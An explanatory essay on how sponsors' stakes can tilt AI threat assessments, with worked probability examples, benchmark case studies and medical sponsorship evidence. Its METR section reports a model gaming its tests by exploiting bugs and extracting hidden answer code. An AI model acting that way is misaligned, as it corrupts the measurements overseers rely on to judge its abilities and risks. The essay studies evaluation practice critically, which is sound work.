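# Sponsor influence on AI threat models and capability assessments, and how to test for it

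## What does it mean for an AI threat assessment to serve its sponsor?

An AI threat assessment is a published judgement of what harm an artificial intelligence system could cause, either by itself or through people's use of it, and how likely that harm is. Most of the prominent ones come from the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The companies test their models before release and publish results alongside the product. The government bodies run their own tests, sometimes before a model is on sale. Legislators, investors and journalists rely on both because few outsiders have the access, money or staff to repeat the work.

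Companies and governments gain or lose by what an AI threat assessment concludes. A *sponsor* is any body that pays for, commissions, controls or publishes an assessment and has a stake in its result. *Sponsor influence* is any effect of that stake on what the assessors study, how they measure it or how they report it, whether or not anyone intended it. Some sponsors benefit if the danger looks large, which encourages *threat inflation* (presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports), and others benefit if it looks small.

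### Threat models and capability assessments

A *threat model* is a statement of who could cause which harm, by what route, with what resources and against which defences. For example, a person with no laboratory training, a small budget and an internet connection might try to make a biological weapon from written instructions. They would have to learn laboratory work from text, which is hard, and get past suppliers' customer screening.

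A *capability assessment* is narrower. It is a measurement or judgement of what an AI system can do, usually based on tests under stated conditions. To match the example, researchers might give forty untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory procedure, let half consult an AI model and the other half only a search engine, and count how many in each group finish. The search-engine group is the *baseline*, and any improvement over it due to the model is *uplift*.

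The count tests the threat model's assumption that a lack of bench skill stops novices. The assumption stands if volunteers with the model do no better than those without it, but if they do much better, harm is easier to cause than the experts thought. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this kind of obstacle a "bottleneck". When a model can remove the bottlenecks, the developer may add safeguards or run a more demanding test, in which novices attempt a simulation of the whole chain of steps with and without the model. For weaker models, developers often use a cheaper method, comparing benchmark scores with those of an older model they already judged safe enough to release.

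Threat models also shape the tests, because experts write the scenarios first and the scenarios determine which tests people build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives the same order for hacking: map the pathways to a bad outcome, design evaluations aimed at them, then add safeguards where necessary. Whoever writes the threat model therefore decides much of what will be measured before any testing begins. For example, a scenario about novices leads to tests on novices, and those tests don't show how much the model would help a trained microbiologist.

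A capability score does not measure danger. To get from "most of the novices finished the procedure" to "this model endangers the public," an assessor has to guess how many people want to do such a thing, how good the screening is, and whether the harmless procedure in the test resembles a harmful one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced models as nascent and says that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Two honest assessors can therefore interpret the same results differently, and a sponsor's interest can influence which interpretation an assessor chooses.

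The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit that draws on the expertise of member companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its definitions come from an interested party. They are still sensible, and readers can check that by reading them.

### Interest, influence, framing and falsehood

People who accuse a company of hyping or hiding a danger often confuse four charges: that the company has an interest, that the interest influenced the work, that the report misleads, and that the report is false. The example of the forty volunteers shows how these differ. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 12 of the 20 people with the model finish the procedure, compared with 9 of the 20 with the search engine.

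The company has an *interest* if it plans to launch the model next month and an alarming result would delay the launch. It has that interest before the study begins, and would have it even if the study were perfect. In medicine, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or promotion, will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as valid research or a patient's welfare. By that definition, a conflict exists even if the secondary interest never affects anyone's judgement. The *Principles* adds that most secondary interests are legitimate, within limits, and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one.

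*Influence* begins when the sponsor's interest changes the assessment. For example, the team might pick an easy procedure on which search-engine users also do well, or stop at forty volunteers because the launch date leaves no time for more. The write-up may still accurately describe what the team did.

*Misleading framing* is a mismatch between the evidence and the impression that readers take away. "We found no statistically significant uplift" would be true of these numbers, but it would reassure readers far more than the data justify. With groups of twenty, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about half the time, and a study would need roughly 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 15 percentage points. The alarming headline "AI raises novices' success rate by a third" would also be true, and just as misleading. Framing is *self-serving*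 when it leads readers to a conclusion that is useful to the sponsor and stronger than the evidence supports.

*Falsehood* would be reporting nine against nine.

None of these charges proves another. An analyst with no stake in a result can frame it badly out of ignorance, and a tired analyst can publish a wrong number that hurts her own employer. A stake in the result can even encourage accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may benefit from telling others, so that they can reduce the risk.

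The charges also need different evidence. Funding rounds, launch dates and official mandates show an interest. Showing influence requires comparing study designs across sponsors or obtaining internal documents. Showing framing requires comparing the summary with the data, and showing falsehood requires getting the raw data or repeating the test. Many public accusations establish only an interest. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argued in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* that AI companies use fear as a sales pitch. She also acknowledged that, without insight into Anthropic's Mythos model, it was difficult to gauge how far the company's warnings about it veered into scaremongering, and outsiders are usually in that position.

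### What an interest proves

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. A closely related fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, is dismissing an argument because the person making it stands to benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists who produce studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the law. Critics may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound.

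Judging a belief by its origin is not always a fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, worked out when the origin bears on whether the belief is true. If a belief comes from a reliable process, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, its origin is a good reason to think it true. If it comes from an unreliable process, such as wishful thinking or a toy that gives random yes-or-no answers, its origin gives no support. But that doesn't show the belief is false, since a random toy is right about half the time. Inferring falsehood from origin would require an "anti-reliable" process, one that produces false beliefs much more often than true ones, and Klement thinks those are rare.

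If a company would announce that its new model is dangerous whatever the tests showed, the announcement is no evidence of whether it is. A reader who concludes "they are only saying that to raise money, so the model must be harmless" is mistakenly treating the announcement as reliable evidence that the model is safe. The same goes for "they only say it is safe because they want to sell it, so it must be dangerous".

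An interest is evidence all the same, and a little probability shows how. A reader who hears a report of danger should update by this rule:

odds of danger after the report = odds before × P(report | danger) ÷ P(report | no danger)

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that a danger is real (the figures here are again invented). A laboratory with no stake reports danger 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. The ratio of those rates is 9, so after a report of danger the reader should end at 90%. A sponsor that benefits from alarm reports real danger just as often, but also reports danger in 60% of the cases where there is none. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader should end at 60%. A sponsor that always reports danger has a ratio of 1, which leaves the reader at even odds. The sponsor's interest reduces how much the report should raise the reader's estimate,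 but in none of these cases should the report lower it. The same rule explains why a *finding against interest* (a published result that harms the sponsor's own position) can carry unusual weight. If a company that is harmed by alarm reports danger in half of the real cases and in only 2% of the others, the ratio is 25 and the reader should end at about 96%.

Who funded an assessment matters, even though sponsors may naturally ask people to judge only the work. The National Academies committee found the same argument from doctors inadequate for three reasons. Most people affected by a professional decision cannot judge whether it was right. Those who can may not be able to until the damage is done. And many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides, so acceptance depends on whether people trust whoever made the decision. These reasons apply even more strongly to AI,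 since outsiders often cannot examine the model at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that society needs trustworthy risk assessments and that these benefit when the assessor has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

The reply has some merit, though, because the sponsor's interest matters less the more a reader can check. A specialist who has the prompts, the raw scores and access to the model can rerun the test, and so has little reason to care who paid for the original.

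### Who gains from which answer

The stakes below are inferences from how each party earns its money, budget or standing, not findings about anyone's conduct. *Open-weight* models are models whose trained parameters anyone may download.

| Party | What a high estimate of danger brings | What a low estimate of danger brings |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A signal of power to investors and customers; support for rules that burden rivals | Permission to release; a weaker case for regulation |
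| Government security bodies | A bigger budget and mandate; grounds for restricting foreign models | Support for a government's growth policy; easier relations with the companies they test |
| Security vendors | Demand for defensive products | Confidence in the AI tools that they sell themselves |
| Chip sellers | State spending on domestic computing, if governments see AI as decisive for security | Fewer export controls and fewer limits on large computing clusters |
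| Makers of open-weight models | An argument that defenders need the same tools as attackers | Freedom to publish models that nobody can recall |
| Philanthropic funders | Vindication of grants that assumed the danger; more co-funders | A claim that past grants worked; freedom to move money elsewhere |
| Professional critics | Audience, grants and posts for those who warn of catastrophe | Audience and standing for those who call AI overrated |

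Every cell has an entry, but some sponsors gain more from one column than the other. A security vendor plainly benefits more from alarm. A maker of open-weight models probably benefits more from calm, because alarm about models that nobody can withdraw once released quickly leads to proposals to stop their publication.

The vendors' row matters because other people use vendors' figures in their arguments. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on why developers cannot adequately evaluate themselves, cites the security company CrowdStrike for the claim that adversaries injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. The figure may well be right, but because CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, a careful reader would want to know how the company counted.

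Critics have stakes too, and these are not always obvious. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports a briefing at which Senén Barro, who directs a university AI research centre, saw no basis for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk. He also said that academic research had fallen behind the leading companies because governments had neglected public investment. The head of a public research centre has something to gain if people believe this second claim. By the reasoning above, his interest doesn't refute the claim or even weaken it much, since anyone can look up research budgets.

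### Why a developer is pulled both ways

The developer has more at stake on both sides than any of the other parties, and it also publishes most of the tests.

Describing a model as dangerous also advertises its power. Investors can infer that a model able to break into well-defended software can presumably also do a great deal of well-paid work. Ramón López de Mántaras, the founder of a Spanish AI research institute, said at the SMC Spain briefing that attributing human capabilities to models makes them look extraordinarily advanced and exaggerates the technology to investors, customers and the public.

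Danger can also justify rules, which take a larger share of revenue from smaller rivals than from the leader. A testing regime with a fixed cost of $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. This shows only that a motive could exist. A developer may also want binding rules for a more innocent reason, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for outside audits of the leading companies, warns that voluntary audits put responsible developers at a disadvantage because they pay for audits that others can skip. Such a developer has a selfish reason to want the rules to bind everyone, and that might also be good policy.

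The incentive to understate risk is more immediate. Most large developers have published safety frameworks that list capabilities too dangerous to release without safeguards. A test result above such a threshold therefore brings expense and delay that a result below it avoids. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet launch dates. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that developers scope their evaluations to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible. It also calls self-evaluation "structurally incapable" of ensuring safety, but incentives alone cannot establish that, because they make bias likely without showing how large it is.

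Competition can influence even how danger is defined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses whether developers should measure added risk against a fixed reference point or one that moves as the risk landscape changes. It says a fixed point is clear and consistent but could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards. A moving point may allow "risk creep", in which each step looks small but the total keeps growing. The Forum deserves credit for stating this trade-off openly, but falling behind competitors is a commercial concern, and the paper includes it in a discussion of how to decide what counts as dangerous.

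A developer can satisfy both pulls at once by finding that its model is alarmingly capable without safeguards and acceptably safe with the ones it has built. Honest tests may show exactly that, since a competent and careful developer would hope to achieve the same result. Still, a reader should look separately at the evidence for each claim.

These opposing incentives also create a problem for critics. If they take a warning as proof that the company is selling fear, and a reassurance as proof that it is hiding risk, then no report could count against the theory of self-interest, and the theory explains nothing. An accusation is worth testing only if it could turn out to be wrong, so critics have to say in advance which way the company's interest pushes its estimates, for which audience and when. For example, they might predict that risk estimates will be low in the weeks before a launch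 and high in the months before a share offering.

### Influence without intent

This can happen without anyone lying or even noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of many experiments, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) proposed that people who want to reach a certain conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that would support it, and accept it only if they can build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university, for example, recalls more of her successes than her failures. Because she doesn't see that her search is biased, she keeps what Kunda, following earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity".

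Motivated reasoning has limits, because strong contrary evidence often leads people to accept unwelcome conclusions. It should therefore do the least harm where a test gives a clear answer and the most where the result needs interpretation. AI threat assessment needs a lot of interpretation. For example, evaluators have to judge whether a failed attempt reflects a limit of the model or of the prompt, and whether a 15-point gap is worrying. They can find respectable reasons for the answer they prefer, whether they hope for a launch or a headline.

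In experiments by Philip Tetlock that the review describes, people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the information. If the same is true of organisations, a promise of outside scrutiny should help most when it comes before the tests begin. The finding may not carry over, because the subjects were individuals in psychology experiments, not companies with launch dates to meet. Kunda also reports cases in which the wish to be accurate failed to reduce bias or made the judgement worse.

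Staff selection can slant an assessment even when nobody's reasoning is biased. Suppose that, of ten equally competent researchers, five think catastrophic AI risk is likely and five think it is remote. A company whose founders talk about catastrophe will attract more of the first group, and a company whose founders mock such talk will attract more of the second. When each researcher reports an ambiguous result as they see it, the two companies will publish different conclusions, even though an outsider who interviewed the researchers would find them all sincere. Funders select grantees, and think tanks select fellows, in much the same way.

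An assessment can also serve its sponsor through the choice of what to study. The assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. The Forum's stated reason is that these could cause severe harm, especially to national security, and that is a good reason. But a company could run all of those tests flawlessly and publish every number without producing any evidence about fraud or bad advice to people in distress. Nobody can tell from the test results, however accurate, whether the harms were chosen for their severity or for convenience.

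## Where in an assessment can the sponsor's interest enter?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help criminals break into hospital computer networks. Before publishing an answer, its staff have to decide which criminals to imagine, what to count, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and which number to report most prominently. Few of these decisions have a single right answer, and each can make the model look more or less dangerous without anyone reporting a false number.

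### The question and the attacker

The staff begin by choosing what kind of attacker will use the model. If experienced hackers operate it, it will probably contribute to more successful break-ins than if beginners do, and so look more dangerous. The reverse can happen if the study measures uplift, because the experts might have got in without the model and the beginners have more to gain from it.

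They also choose the targets. A model tends to look more dangerous when tested on old, well-documented software flaws than on new ones, partly because its training data may have described the old ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, gives results for both. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. Exposure in training need not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But the choice of flaws also affects how the models compare, because Astra looks fairly close to Sol on the older test and far ahead on the newer one.

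The sponsor's interest can also affect which version of a model is tested. OpenAI ran the older benchmark on Astra without the safeguards in the public version, which refuses to write such attacks. Testing without safeguards makes the model look more dangerous, but it makes sense if the threat model includes someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards. For ordinary customers, it makes sense to test the public version, which will look less dangerous. Governments face similar choices, as CAISI did when it picked benchmarks for comparing models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones.

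### What counts as an AI attack

The developer might also want to know how often criminals already use AI against hospitals and other organisations. The answer depends on the definition. Counting every attack by a gang that uses AI for anything, for example, gives a higher figure than counting only attacks in which investigators recovered AI-written code. The narrower count is probably too low, since investigators rarely find the criminals' chatbot logs.

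Using a very broad definition, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported that criminals who use AI carried out 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks (80.83%), which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the cybersecurity programme at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

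The paper's 81% figure comes from labelling gangs, not from examining attacks. The paper lists eight gangs as users of AI, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, the count behind the 81%. A gang that once used a chatbot to polish an email would have its whole year's attacks included. LockBit contributed 815 attacks, so reclassifying that one gang would cut the share to 52%.

The denominator is also strange. A later table in the paper lists ten "AI associated" gangs, and their 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811, the paper's total for all recorded attacks. The total therefore seems to leave out every gang that isn't on the list. If so, 81% is eight gangs' share of the attacks by those ten, and doesn't measure their share of ransomware attacks as a whole.

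The evidence that the eight gangs used AI was also thin. For several gangs, the paper cites advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, pointed out that none of those advisories mention AI. She also noted that Safe Security sells an AI product for managing cyber risk. The paper urges organisations to adopt AI defences and cites a post on Safe Security's blog to support one of them.

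Security researchers ridiculed the paper that autumn. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, Kevin Beaumont dismissed its findings as almost complete nonsense, and MIT Sloan withdrew it, saying it was updating the paper after recent reviews. The withdrawal doesn't show what share of attacks involve AI, or prove that Safe Security's interest caused the mistake. But the error in the definition suited the company, and the authors could make it without inventing any attacks.

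### The baseline

In the hospital test, the model looks more dangerous if the baseline is criminals with no tools than if it is criminals with a search engine and the usual hacking software.

Reasonable human baselines can differ widely, as they do for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, states in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%. Both could be right, because the first figure concerns whether people can finish the games and the second concerns how efficiently a typical person plays them. The OpenAI report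 gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 38.3% on the public games, which looks poor if the baseline is 100% but close to human performance if it is 48%.

How the baseline is calculated also affects the result. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished. Excluding people who got stuck makes the baseline harder for a model to beat. Astra still used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, so a more lenient baseline would only have widened its lead.

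### Elicitation and repeated attempts

*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, computing time and extra attempts. More elicitation makes a model look more dangerous. A developer that stops after two prompts will measure less ability than one that spends a month trying, and outsiders can't tell whether a low result reflects a weak model or too little effort.

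The number of attempts alone can change the picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the model breaks into the test network in 10% of single attempts. In ten attempts, it gets in at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The developer could truthfully report either figure. It could also run just ten attempts and, if they all failed, truthfully report that the model never got in. All ten would fail in 35% of such tests.

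But attempts usually aren't independent, and the formula then overstates the gain from repeating them. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, it should have solved 96% within four attempts. According to OpenAI, it solved 68.7%. Presumably some tasks suited the model and it failed others however often it tried.

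Whether one attempt or ten is the fairer test depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A criminal who can attack a hospital's network repeatedly without anyone noticing needs only one success, so the figure for ten attempts is closer to the real danger. If the first failure sets off an alarm and the hospital shuts him out, the figure for one attempt is closer. A report that gives either figure without the number of tries the attacker gets leaves out part of the threat model.

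### The harness

A *harness* is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A better harness makes the model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous.

When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long. They mattered more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

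OpenAI has a reasonable case for preferring the adapter. When OpenAI investigated Sol's low scores in July 2026, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once it grew too long. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product don't work like that. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to the 38.3% mentioned above. The richer harness is usually the right one for a threat assessment, because criminals will leave the model's memory on. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

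OpenAI's launch announcement compared results from different harnesses. Its opening paragraphs claim that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and its results table puts that figure beside 7.8% for Sol. A footnote explains that Astra ran on OpenAI's own harness, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as the technology news site TNW pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The announcement shows a gap of 92 points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

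Fifty-five points is still a huge improvement, and ARC Prize described Astra as a step change, though it said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could have made its point without the mismatched comparison. It also had reason to know that the comparison was unfair to the older model, because five weeks earlier it had published an experiment in which the same two settings nearly tripled that model's score.

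### The scoring rule

After the model attempts the tasks, someone has to decide which attempts succeeded. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, published three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of test runs (METR, 2026).

METR was estimating the model's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled human would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can run for ten hours. It might finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

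Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
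|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

All three rows score the same behaviour by Sol under different rules. Under the usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the most generous rule, it can do nearly seven working weeks of human labour. A company could pick one row to impress investors or another to reassure regulators.

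Counting cheating as failure makes sense when measuring useful work, since a customer who asks for a program doesn't want a stolen answer. But it may understate danger, because a model that breaks into a test's hidden files has shown some of the skill that a hospital should worry about. Counting every cheat as a success would overstate danger, because a shortcut through a badly built test may have no equivalent in a real network.

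METR handled this well by publishing all three numbers, saying it considered none of them robust, and warning that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review.

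### The danger threshold

Suppose the hospital test ends with a success rate of 65% in ten attempts. Somebody still has to decide whether that is dangerous, and a lower threshold makes more models count as dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a level called "Critical". OpenAI wrote the definition and decides which models meet it, and it decided that Astra does for cybersecurity. METR also relied on OpenAI's definition when it judged that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

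Statistical thresholds have a similar effect. A stricter standard of significance makes it easier to report that a study found nothing, which became an issue with OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats.

A sponsor that knows the threshold can choose a test to suit it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much someone can gain this way without lying or hiding anything. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and both know this proportion. The judge convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but has to report its result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

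Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because a 30% probability of guilt is below her threshold. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions from a less accurate investigation, one that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each flagged defendant then has a 50% probability of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60.

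She knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she reasons correctly from the result. Even so, only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation, because it doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she rightly convicts 30 and rightly acquits 40, so she is still right about 70.

Suppose that instead of a judge there is an official who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and who will restrict it at 50%. A sponsor that wants restrictions should choose a test that every dangerous model and 3/7 of the harmless ones fail. The official will then restrict the model 60% of the time. Likewise, if the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is safe and will approve it at 50%, a sponsor that wants it released should choose a test that every safe model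 and 3/7 of the dangerous ones pass.

When the starting belief is below the threshold, the best the sponsor can achieve is simple to calculate:

maximum chance of action = starting belief ÷ threshold

Here the sponsor can get the decision it wants 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of the time. If the official required 90% confidence before acting, that would fall to 33%, so a more demanding official is harder to exploit. With a perfect test, the sponsor would get that decision only 30% of the time in either case.

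Real sponsors have more freedom than this prosecutor in that they can often keep a result to themselves, and their readers seldom know how many harmless models would fail the test. But they are at a disadvantage in having to guess what the official believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, the guilty share could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. A prosecutor who guesses too high will design an investigation that flags too many innocent people. The probability of guilt among those flagged then falls below 50%, and the judge convicts nobody. Similarly, a sponsor can design a test so alarmist that officials disregard it.

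### Which results to publish

*Selective reporting* means publishing some results and withholding others according to what they show. It can mislead even when every published number is accurate.

Suppose the developer has ten equally able versions of its model and tests each once. Luck pushes each score up or down, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard deviations above the true ability. Publishing only that score would overstate the model's ability by about 15 points, and publishing only the lowest would understate it by the same amount. The developer could therefore use the highest score to impress customers in its marketing and the lowest to reassure readers of its safety report.

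*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into a score for each model. Over three months, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private versions. Google tested 10 in the same period. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

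"The Leaderboard Illusion" doesn't report how much Meta gained from testing private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, because the researchers couldn't see those versions' scores. Instead, they submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked good in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

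A gap of 17 points between identical copies is about what chance would produce, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. That is what makes picking the best score profitable. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally able versions would score about 20 points too high. (The researchers also simulated the gain, but their paper gives two figures that don't fit together: about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.)

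Picking the best of several versions isn't always misleading. If the versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score will tend to be better, and customers benefit if the company releases it. Some of its lead will still be due to luck, though, and Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed their model to visitors less often than rival models. Cohere has a stake in the result, but anyone can check the reasoning about picking the best of many scores, and the experiment with identical copies is easy to repeat.

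A smaller kind of selection, reporting the highest score across settings, is routine. OpenAI notes that the scores in its Astra announcement are the highest at any level of reasoning effort. This hardly mattered for ARC-AGI-3 in the adapter harness, where scores at all six levels fell between 96.7% and 99.9%. It would have mattered a great deal in the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

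### The headline

The developer can truthfully describe its hospital test result with either of two headlines. "AI breaks into hospital network in two out of three tests" is true if a test means ten attempts, and "AI fails to break into hospital network nine times out of ten" is true if it means one. Most people will read only the headline, and the first makes the model look more dangerous.

Claims also tend to get stronger as people repeat them. In the body of the ransomware paper, Siegel and colleagues attributed 80.83% of attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", but in the executive summary they wrote that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks." By September 2025 the claim had reached the trade press, where Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks, and that criminals were using AI systems able to run whole campaigns by themselves. The number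 stayed the same, but its meaning changed from the share of attacks by gangs that use AI for something to the share that AI carried out.

Journalists also did some of this work for OpenAI. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the different harnesses. This was avoidable, because ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores. Buntz's (2026) launch-day article, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave both results and the reason for the difference in its headline.

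## How much does sponsorship change findings where it has been measured?

A sponsor has many chances to tilt an assessment, but sponsored findings may differ from other findings a lot or hardly at all. Medicine has the best evidence on the size of the difference. Companies fund many trials of their own products, universities and governments fund others, and most published trials name their funders, so researchers can compare results by funder.

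### Drugs and medical devices

The main source is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Andreas Lundh and four colleagues published in 2017 through Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsorship. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

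The reviewers pooled the comparisons as *risk ratios*, which here means the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Feature | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
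| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent trials favour a drug, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 company trials do. The difference is real but probably smaller than many people who distrust drug companies would guess. Conclusions also match results less often in company studies. If they matched in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would match in only about 75 of 100 company studies. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be of much use. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

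The reviewers found no sign that companies run sloppier trials, which would be the obvious explanation for the difference in findings. Industry studies did no worse on the standard warning signs, such as how the researchers allocated patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, and whether they left out some of the outcomes they had measured. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

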